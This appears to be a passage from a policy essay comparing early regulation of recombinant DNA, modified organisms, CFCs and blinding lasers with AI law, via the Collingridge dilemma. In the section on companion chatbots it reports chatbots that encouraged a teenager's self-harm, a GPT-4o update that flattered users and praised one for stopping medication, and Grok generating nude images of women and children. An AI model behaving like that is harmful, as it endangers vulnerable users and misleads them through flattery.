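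The Council of the European Communities' *Directive 1990/220* (1990) gave member states until October 1991 to write it into national law. The first genetically modified whole food, the Flavr Savr tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994, so in 1990 no company yet had a business in such foods to defend. Public opposition in Europe grew after modified soya arrived in 1996, and the EU approved no new modified crops from late 1998 to 2004. The European Parliament and Council's stricter *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002, limiting consents to ten years and requiring monitoring after sale. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were riskier to health than conventional foods.

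### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were stable and not toxic. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the danger. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

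Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry resisted wider limits. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Scientists still disagreed about the cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol required its parties to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then halve it by the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join. Governments had to impose the limits on their own companies. DuPont, the largest producer,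 had begun to support international limits in 1986. It was working on substitutes, and a law that applied only in the United States was a greater threat to its business than international limits were.

The parties later tightened the treaty, agreeing in 1992 to end CFC production in richer countries by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The Protocol came 853 days after Farman's paper, when the ozone layer was already damaged. But because skin cancers can take decades to develop, it came early enough to protect most of the people whom the radiation would have injured.

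### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distance and mark targets, but a laser can also destroy the retina. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) starts its account in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

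Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which gathered evidence from laser specialists, eye doctors and psychiatrists from 1989 to 1991. It had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. In 1994 it published a brochure, *Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded in the First World War on the cover. Governments remained fairly indifferent until the spring of 1995, when the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser for sale and advertised that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a treaty on 1 September.

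States adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, as a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not incidental blinding by lasers with other legitimate uses. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) credits this limit with bringing in many of the major military powers. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four others refused, arguing that a production ban would require verification. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol provides for no inspections and permits stockpiling. The protocol binds governments and affects arms makers only through them. Still, the United States cancelled its rifle laser during the conference, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product.

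The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC's statement that day, which Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces, called it the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. This claim is slightly too strong. Doswald-Beck mentions a laser sight that Britain had put on warships in the early 1980s, and Inter Press Service reported unsubstantiated claims that armies had used lasers in the Iran-Iraq war. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) says more carefully that the ban came before wide-scale deployment.

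### How early the early rules were

| Case | First credible warning | First serious harm | Enactment | First enforceable day | Warning to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | June 1973 | None known | 23 June 1976 | 23 June 1976 | 3 years |
| EU directive on modified organisms | February 1975 | None known | 23 April 1990 | October 1991 | 15 years |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | Ozone loss reported, 16 May 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 13 years |
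| Blinding-laser protocol | October 1986 | None confirmed | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 9 years |

Three of the four rules came nine years or more after the warning, and they preceded the harm because it was slow to arrive or never came. If a technology had become dangerous within three or four years of a credible warning, rules made at that pace would have been too late. Only the NIH guidelines, which needed neither a legislature nor a treaty, came fast enough. SB 53 was also fairly quick, if its warning is dated to the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules.

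### Conditions that may have helped

Five conditions could explain why governments acted in time. The gradings below are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Modified organisms | Ozone | Blinding lasers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Low commercial stakes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Available substitutes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
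| Measurable warning sign | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fear borrowed from an earlier harm | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Having only a few actors to regulate probably helps most when a government or funder has power over them. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, and a few governments could together control most of the world's CFC production. Only a few companies train frontier models, but they work in rival countries, and no public funder can restrain them by withdrawing money.

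Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition of low commercial stakes. In 1975, Berg and his colleagues could write that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Genentech, the company that would do most to change that, was founded in April 1976, about eleven weeks before the guidelines came out. When the AI laws arrived, the companies they covered already had large businesses to protect. The ozone case shows that rules can come before harm even when the stakes are high, but there the largest producer, DuPont, wanted everyone to face the same limit. Stuart Russell describes AI executives who would slow down if their competitors had to, which suggests a similar interest. But DuPont also hoped to sell a substitute, and the AI executives have no comparable product. A smaller or more specialised model can do some of the same work, but customers pay for a frontier model largely because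 it can do things the others can't.

Farman's team had ozone measurements going back to 1957, all taken at one place with one type of instrument. The laser campaigners could cite known retinal injuries and working weapons. AI developers can measure a model's abilities, but there is no agreed way to convert a test score into a probability of disaster. The recombinant DNA case suggests that lawmakers do not always need such a measure, since NIH acted without one.

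Fear is easier to arouse. Time's *Doomsday* likened the 1974 pause to physicists' 1939 attempt to keep atomic data from Germany, the ozone campaign could draw on the fear of cancer, and the ICRC could show its photograph of gassed soldiers. People who warn about AI can point to Chernobyl and the atomic bomb.

A sixth condition may be that the rule leaves most of the activity alone. Most gene-splicing experiments resumed after Asilomar, the ban on blinding laser weapons let soldiers keep their laser range-finders, and the Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. SB 53 also requires little of developers, but unlike the earlier rules, it doesn't prohibit or limit any specific thing.

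These four cases are too few to support a theory of early regulation. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can illustrate at most four of them. The cases were also chosen because a rule came early, so they cannot show how often the same conditions failed to produce an early rule. Leaded petrol suggests that this sometimes happened. In the early 1920s a few American companies controlled the lead additive, its market was new, alcohol could do much the same job in an engine, and physicians had long known that lead was a poison. Five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. Sales resumed in 1926 after a government inquiry, and federal limits on lead in petrol did not come until the 1970s.

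### The case against acting early

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legal restrictions should come after innovation. He finds a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The English Crown responded to the printing press with licences and censors. American comic-book publishers of the 1950s, afraid of regulation, adopted a code that constrained their work for decades. Minnesota required elevators to have licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

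Dickinson's explanation of why such laws turn out badly is more persuasive than the history. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that much of what legislators need to know is scattered among users and firms, and that some of it does not exist until people have tried the technology. Lawmakers therefore ask the companies, and the biggest companies recommend rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Laws are also hard to revise. Congress passed its computer-crime statute in the 1980s with hackers in mind, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2021 that it does not cover people who misuse data they are allowed to see. Dickinson would leave most new problems to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which courts can apply after someone has been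 harmed.

His historical cases do little to support waiting where the first injury might be a catastrophe. The press and comic books spread ideas, while elevators killed people one at a time or in small groups. He also describes the early elevators as dangerous, so the elevator laws were not early rules. The point about entrenchment applies better to AI, although SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers, which should limit the burden on newcomers.

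The NIH guidelines are a fairer test, because they preceded any harm and NIH itself came to think them too strict. Johnson reports that by 1978 they had proved unnecessarily restrictive. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the precautions for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Many scientists had thus spent three to five years taking precautions they turned out not to need. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. So Dickinson is right that an early rule can suppress experiment.

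Dickinson's argument about entrenchment is weaker. Genentech built its insulin gene from synthetic DNA, which faced lighter restrictions, and beat the Harvard team. The rule did tilt the competition, but it favored a two-year-old company over an established university. The guidelines did not become rigid either. NIH issued a full revision 912 days after the original, with a procedure for further changes. In 1982 its advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary but voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Dickinson could fairly reply that the guidelines adapted because they were not a statute. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had preferred guidelines for that reason, and if Congress had passed one of the twelve bills, the excessive restrictions might have lasted much longer. But that objection applies to any rule that is hard to change,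 whether it comes before or after harm.

The European directive supports him better. It exempted older techniques with long safety records, such as altering plants with radiation or chemicals, and its successor kept that exemption. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that newer gene-editing methods did not qualify, even though they can make smaller and more precise changes than the older techniques. The EU has only one commercially grown modified crop, a type of maize, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. Early legislation does not explain all of this, since several governments blocked approvals that the directive would have allowed.

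Defenders of early rules reply that such accounts count only the drawbacks. People can name the experiments that a rule delayed, but they can't identify the people a successful rule protected. The reply is sound, but anyone could use it to defend a useless rule, so it needs independent evidence of what would have happened without the rule. For thalidomide, that evidence exists by accident, because other countries sold the drug while American review held it up. For ozone, scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without CFC controls and found that it would lose about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

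Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA research provided evidence that the original danger was probably small, at least for the common experiments. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. For most of that time, the precautions were much looser than in 1976. This does not make the first guidelines a mistake, since nobody could have known it in 1976 and underestimating the danger might have caused irreversible harm.

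## The Collingridge dilemma and what it predicts for frontier models

When NIH made its precautions for gene-splicing too strict, it could relax them within a few years. If it had made them too lax, the mistake might have been much harder to correct, because companies would by then have invested in the looser methods. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that governments can easily change a technology only before they know what needs changing, and that by the time they find out, change has become slow and expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls frontier AI "a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma", and many writers on AI law would agree.

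### Too early to know, too late to change

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change it. Collingridge thought that one of these conditions was usually missing. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee its social effects well enough to justify restricting it (the information half of the dilemma). Once the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (the power half).

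Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could have changed the design of cars or limited their use without much trouble, but it could not have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the demand for oil. These effects are now well known, but few governments can do much about them quickly.

Collingridge attributes the change to entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and dependent systems around a technology. Other technologies adapt to it, so altering it means altering them too. For example, towns spread out because people have cars, and people then need cars to get around. These dependencies would make change expensive even without opposition, and there is usually opposition as well. Parson's law review essay, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts more weight on the firms and users who acquire an interest in keeping a technology as it is.

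One of the book's longer cases, on energy planning, shows that caution can also cause entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts how planners assumed, to be safe, that energy demand would grow fast, and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more, and demand rose as forecast. The planners thought of error mainly as a shortage, so overbuilding looked safer to them than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered generators. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The forecast helped make itself true, so experience could not show the planners that they had been wrong. AI developers may be in a similar position. If each company trains a larger model because it assumes its rivals will, every company will see its assumption confirmed.

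Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well. Nobody could have foreseen it in 1908, but its danger was public long before it was widely used. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes the protest and scientific dispute that followed the refinery deaths of 1924. Collingridge attributed the subsequent decades of delay to the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling recount that a single authority dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s and that his findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Early information is therefore not enough if the people best placed to interpret it are wrong or depend on the industry concerned.

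### Choosing what is easy to correct

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he thought that efforts to forecast a technology's effects would mostly fail. He wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. He did not conclude that control was impossible, or that governments should ban new technologies while they still could.

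According to Genus and Stirling, researchers who cite the dilemma often reduce this remedy to watching for errors, but Collingridge gave more specific advice. He recommended keeping several technical options open so that nobody has to rely on one. He wanted decision-makers to consider the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where they could not estimate it, he wanted them to prefer low fixed costs, since they would then lose less by giving up. He also preferred systems that perform almost as well after a wrong decision as after the right one.

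Many small units usually meet these conditions better than a few large ones. The warning signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He accepted that using small units for flexibility means giving up economies of scale.

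Frontier models have some of these warning signs. Training one takes months rather than the many years a nuclear plant needs, but it requires enormous spending on data centres and specialised chips. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor use, correct faults and withdraw the model. It loses most of its ability to correct faults if it publishes the weights. Many customers could switch to a competitor's model without rebuilding everything. So a single model may be easy to replace even as society's dependence on frontier models becomes very hard to reverse.

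*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that the EU's AI Act is an answer to the dilemma. It points to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under official supervision before selling it and the authorities can stop the trial if something goes badly wrong. This is close to what Collingridge had in mind. Sandboxes should work well for faults that appear in a small trial, but poorly for harms that appear only once millions of people use a system or someone sets out to misuse it.

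### Where the critics have a point

Croy's main objection is that the remedy requires the foresight that Collingridge said nobody has. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes any better than they could have predicted the fumes. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the advice to keep options open means little unless one can tell which will be useful. If a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment, a faster and less flexible approach may be the reasonable one.

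Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is true for some decisions about AI. For example, a developer can know that publishing weights is irreversible without knowing what anyone will do with them. But Croy is right that the developer cannot work out from this alone how much benefit to give up to keep the weights private. He proposes, more modestly, that when people know little about a technology, they should develop several versions of it and make sure that some are easy to correct. He also doubts that people stay so ignorant for long, since the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

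Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is not very specific about "early" and "late". This is a serious weakness, because a defender of the dilemma could explain any failed rule by calling it premature or overdue. Fixing dates for the warning, the harm and the law reduces the problem. Liebert and Schmidt also worry that his criteria, taken seriously, might end new technologies altogether. Collingridge admits that flexibility costs money, which suggests that he meant a trade-off. But Genus and Stirling report that he also wanted people to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps, which would rule out many decisions.

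Small steps are a problem if the situation calls for large ones. Genus and Stirling cite climate change, which demands fast and widespread change. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

Other critics have accused Collingridge of treating technology as something society controls from outside. He replied in 1985 that technology obviously has a social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling find the reply a little defensive. They object that he never explained who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful interests. Who has control is a practical question for frontier models. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies make many of the important decisions, including what to build, how fast and with which safeguards. A company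 can test and change its model months before any official sees it. The dilemma is therefore milder for the developer than for the state, which lacks some information the developer already has.

Parson accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but thinks history is less gloomy than Collingridge suggests. New technologies often do harm through familiar pollutants or uses of energy. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. Engineers have also made some poorly understood systems, such as civil aviation, safe by building in several layers of protection. When the danger came from research, as with recombinant DNA, knowledge was weakest, but public funders had unusually strong control.

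Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson calls its safety record a success. By his figures, radiation from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima will kill almost no members of the public, and radiation from Chernobyl will kill about 4,000 people. These figures are a better answer to the fear of mass death than to Collingridge's complaint about inflexibility, because nuclear plants are still slow to build and costly to abandon. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge the risk of a rare but very large accident.

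He expects three kinds of risk to stay difficult: risks whose mechanism of harm is newly discovered, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and risks from technologies so loosely defined that one name covers very different activities. Writing well before ChatGPT, he gave AI as an example of the third kind, though it arguably belongs in all three.

### How the pacing problem differs

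Discussions of AI often combine the dilemma with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes the pacing problem both to faster science and technology and to legal and ethical oversight that has become bogged down. Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with an implied call to control technologies while they are young (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*).

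Thierer is wrong about this, because solving either problem would still leave the other. If legislators in 1908 had been able to pass a law in a day, they could have kept pace with the car, but they still would not have known what to do about it. If cars had never changed after 1908, the law would have had decades to catch up with the design, but people would still have built suburbs around it. Thierer also leaves out Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer choices that people can correct, rather than to impose strict controls early.

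The two problems make each other worse. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the pacing problem as compounding the dilemma. If a legislature needs three years to respond once a harm is clear, the technology has three more years to become entrenched. Faster procedures and more expert staff would shorten that delay, but they would help much less if the government does not yet know which harms to look for.

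### When waiting is worth the risk

A small calculation shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. All its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that a hazard is real, and H the harm it would do without any rule. A rule now costs c and averts a share q1 of the harm. Control later, after entrenchment, costs a larger amount K and averts a share q2. A government that acts now pays c whether or not the hazard is real. A government that waits pays K only if the hazard turns out to be real. Their expected losses are

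acting now: c + p(1 − q1)H

waiting: p[K + (1 − q2)H],

so acting now is better when

p × [K + (q1 − q2)H] > c.

Suppose that c = 1, K = 5, H = 100 and q1 = 0.3, so the early rule averts only 30 per cent of the harm because its drafters had to guess. Suppose also that a later, better-informed rule would avert 60 per cent of the harm if it came in time and none if the harm came first. Then q2 is 0.6 multiplied by the chance that the later rule comes in time.

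| Chance that the harm comes before the later rule | q2 | Acting now is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.20 | about 7% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 20% |
| 45% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 33% | 0.40 | never: waiting always wins |

Late control costs five times as much as early control in every row, yet the right decision changes completely depending on whether learning happens faster than entrenchment and irreversible harm. Two people who agree that the hazard is 30 per cent likely should still disagree about acting now if one puts the chance of being too late at 50 per cent and the other at 45. In practice, nobody can estimate that chance to within five points. Entrenchment affects the decision in two ways, because it raises K and may also weaken the later rule, which lowers q2.

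A government can also combine the two with an early rule that averts no harm itself but makes developers report what they know, so that the later rule comes sooner or is better targeted. If this rule also costs 1 and raises q2 from 0.33 to 0.38, it beats waiting when p × 0.05 × 100 exceeds 1, or p exceeds 20 per cent. With q2 at 0.33, the ordinary early rule beats waiting only when p exceeds 50 per cent. This is the best argument for disclosure laws, and it assumes that somebody will read the disclosures and act on them.

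Collingridge would have disliked this calculation because he believed that people deciding about a new technology know too little to give p a value. An official only has to judge whether p is above or below the threshold, which takes less knowledge than giving it a value. But the official also needs q1 and q2, which are at least as hard to know as p.

The calculation also assumes that waiting brings knowledge, but often people learn about a technology only by using it. In the economic model of *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a developer learns whether a technology is harmful by developing it further, and nobody can undo the development: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by scaling up. Scaling up may commit people to something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper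 finds that the best worst-case guarantee across possible learning processes comes from limiting how fast developers may scale up and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. Such a limit would allow time to learn before the technology becomes entrenched, but a government would need to impose it while the evidence was still thin.

### Five predictions

Collingridge's argument implies several forecasts about AI, though he made none himself. Each should be stated with the evidence that would count against it, because the dilemma would explain nothing if it were compatible with every outcome.

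| Prediction for frontier models | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Early laws will require information more than restraint. | An early law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, or lets a regulator block the release. |
| Legal definitions will miss the first real incidents. | The first serious incidents outside a laboratory fall under definitions already in force, and developers have to report them. |
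| Lawmakers will revise the rules in bursts after incidents. | Lawmakers or agencies tighten the rules steadily, including during quiet periods. |
| Control will cost more as revenue and dependence grow. | Governments impose stricter duties on a larger industry at lower cost or against weaker opposition. |
| Nobody will be able to recall released weights. | A developer or government withdraws published weights and few usable copies remain. |

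The prediction about information follows from both halves of the dilemma. Legislators who cannot say which models are dangerous find it hard to justify forbidding any, and companies resist a duty to stop more than a duty to publish. The prediction could still fail, since the European directive on modified organisms imposed restraint in 1990 on evidence of danger no better than there is for AI. Even if the prediction holds, ordinary lobbying could explain the result just as well. Better evidence could help separate the explanations, because restraint should follow if ignorance was the obstacle, but little may change if the obstacle was the industry's influence. Parson gives a further reason for caution about disclosure laws. Formal assessments of new technologies and of environmental impact rarely guided decisions in advance as their designers had hoped, and some "degraded into largely procedural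 requirements".

The second prediction is the riskiest and so the most informative. Drafters have to describe a danger they have not seen, and they will tend to describe the one they have imagined. Parson notes that legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew boundaries that researchers easily avoided. A definition of an AI incident could miss a serious event if the model fell just below the compute threshold, if the developer was using it internally, or if the event was a near miss and the law counted only injuries. A fair test requires settling what a serious incident is before looking at the statutes, because otherwise a critic can always find some event the drafters left out.

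The prediction that rules will be revised in bursts draws as much on Kingdon's account of policy windows as on Collingridge. As a technology becomes entrenched, more people have reason to oppose changes to its rules, so routine amendments stall until an incident brings both new information and temporary political support. Chesterman claims that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", citing the League of Nations and the United Nations, each founded after a world war. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act swiftly without a crisis, as with the Montreal Protocol. NIH's repeated revisions of its guidelines are another exception. If incidents are common, amendments will often follow them by chance, as with steamboat laws, so the test is whether amendments come faster than usual after an incident.

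Parson's work contains the best case against the fourth prediction. Early in a pollution problem, industry can argue that its emissions are too small to matter and that no practical remedy exists. Both arguments weaken as the industry grows and engineers find ways to reduce emissions. Governments, for example, let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards. Frontier AI might follow the same course, especially if safety techniques become cheaper and more people have complaints. But Parson adds that catching up late counts as success only if the environment can withstand the damage in the meantime.

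The difficulty of imposing a control later also depends on the type of control. A duty to test models may become easier to meet with experience, while a duty to switch one off becomes more disruptive with every customer who relies on it. Fable had been out for only three days when a government order led Anthropic to shut it off, so few people had probably built much on it. The same order after two years might have interrupted work in hospitals and banks.

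The prediction that published weights cannot be recalled is close to certain, so its coming true would be little evidence for Collingridge's thesis. Governments can still punish harmful uses or order websites to stop hosting a model, and a dangerous model may matter less once defences have improved, but the weights remain in circulation. The prediction is useful to legislators because it implies that any rule on whether to publish a model's weights has to be in force before the developer publishes them.

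### Whether AI's early warnings change the argument

The information half of the dilemma looks weaker for frontier models than for most of the technologies that Collingridge studied. AI's critics, many of whom build the technology, have been warning of catastrophe for years, whereas the car's critics in 1908 did not foresee the harm it would do. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement, which Carvão and colleagues quote, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities before release, which no car maker could have done for smog or suburban sprawl.

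Early warnings about AI only partly weaken Collingridge's argument that people cannot know enough early on "to warrant controlling" a technology, because a warning may not supply enough knowledge. The 2023 statement does not specify which models are dangerous, how they would cause a disaster or what a government should require of their makers, so a legislator who takes it entirely seriously still has to guess what the law should contain. AI's less dramatic harms have mostly followed the usual order. Carvão and colleagues cite research finding that many of the risks of generative AI became apparent only after the systems were in wide use.

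Where the warnings are good enough, the delay needs another explanation, and Collingridge offered one that his readers tend to forget. He thought that competition between firms or countries makes a technology hard to control, because the competitors all try to be best at the same thing and stop considering alternatives. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, applies a similar idea to governments. States restrict exports, investment and data in the name of national security, which makes it harder for them to learn from one another's regulation. Shen concludes that policy itself deepens the dilemma.

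The effect of further warnings depends on why legislators hold back. If they do not know enough, a clear demonstration of danger should lead to stricter laws even if nobody is hurt. If they hold back because no country or company wants to slow down alone, the demonstration may worry everyone and change very little, as the deaths of the refinery workers did in 1924.

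## Which AI rules preceded harm and which followed it

Governor Newsom signed two AI laws 14 days apart in the autumn of 2025. SB 53 deals with catastrophes that had not happened. SB 243 deals with companion chatbots, and its author introduced it after a teenager died. AI law elsewhere follows a similar pattern, with rules on everyday harms coming after injuries and rules on catastrophic risk coming after experts' warnings, test results or, in Europe, the arrival of a popular product.

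### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, saw how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he warned that brief exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. The warning had little practical importance for decades because few people talked to such programs for company.

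In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, 99 days after the *New York Times* reported the case. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) dates its enactment to 13 October 2025.

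Padilla's statement to the legislature leaves little doubt that the Florida death prompted the bill. He said it had shown "just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes a second case, a 17-year-old with autism who had begun to harm himself. One of his chatbots had brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness, and another had suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules. By July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) also reported that OpenAI had partly withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model after four days because the model flattered users too much. The model had congratulated one user who reported giving up medication.

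The bill also had a precautionary part, borrowed from social media. California had already restricted addictive feeds, though a court had blocked that law. Padilla's original text required outside audits and told operators to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Senate's final analysis, also titled *Companion chatbots*, records that the Assembly narrowed the bill significantly and dropped the audits. The rule on rewards was also removed. The bill still required operators to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that it kept the right of injured people to sue. Congress had handled the 1962 drug amendments similarly.

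SB 243 became law 593 days after Setzer's death and 355 days after the press reported it. That is quick for a bill that started without an earlier draft. The drug and drilling rules that started the same way took six or seven years. One possible reason is that the final version required fairly little of operators. Another is that California already barred bots from posing as people to sell goods or influence votes, so compulsory disclosure was not a new idea. The lag would be longer if measured from the suicide of a Belgian man in early 2023, which his widow blamed on a chatbot. Padilla has since proposed another bill, SB 300. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would require operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

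### Sexual images made without consent

The technology for faking sexual images caused harm almost as soon as it appeared. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Several American states passed laws over the next few years, but Congress did not act until the victims included schoolchildren.

In October 2023 a classmate used an AI app to make nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and circulated them. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Cruz repeatedly cited Berry's case. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the images of Berry were made and more than seven years after the Reddit videos. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such images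 within 48 hours of a victim's request. Platforms had a year to prepare for this duty, so it became enforceable about 31 months after Berry's case.

The American act punishes people who publish such images, but the EU went further and banned the tools that make them. A "nudification" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An app called DeepNude did this in June 2019, and a year later the security company Sensity found that users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The EU's AI Act of 2024 nevertheless required only that people disclose such fakes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mostly to simplify it, that did not include a ban. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs on a large scale. The member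 states and the European Parliament then added a ban to the amendments. The amended Act came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

The AI Act, which people often cite as an early law, gained its rule on nudification about six years after the apps had harmed women in large numbers. But the rule came only about seven months after the Grok episode, probably because legislators were already negotiating a suitable bill.

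### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act was not a response to any single injury. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019 while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, and the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Its stated aims were to protect safety and fundamental rights and to stop member states from dividing the common market with different rules. The 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms had a similar commercial purpose.

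The EU's AI Act was organised by use, which made it hard to apply to models with no particular use. In November 2022 diplomats from the member states agreed on a text that mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 588 days after the Commission proposed the Act. Within months tens of millions of people were using it, and the Parliament wrote duties for the developers of the underlying models. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to modify the Act.

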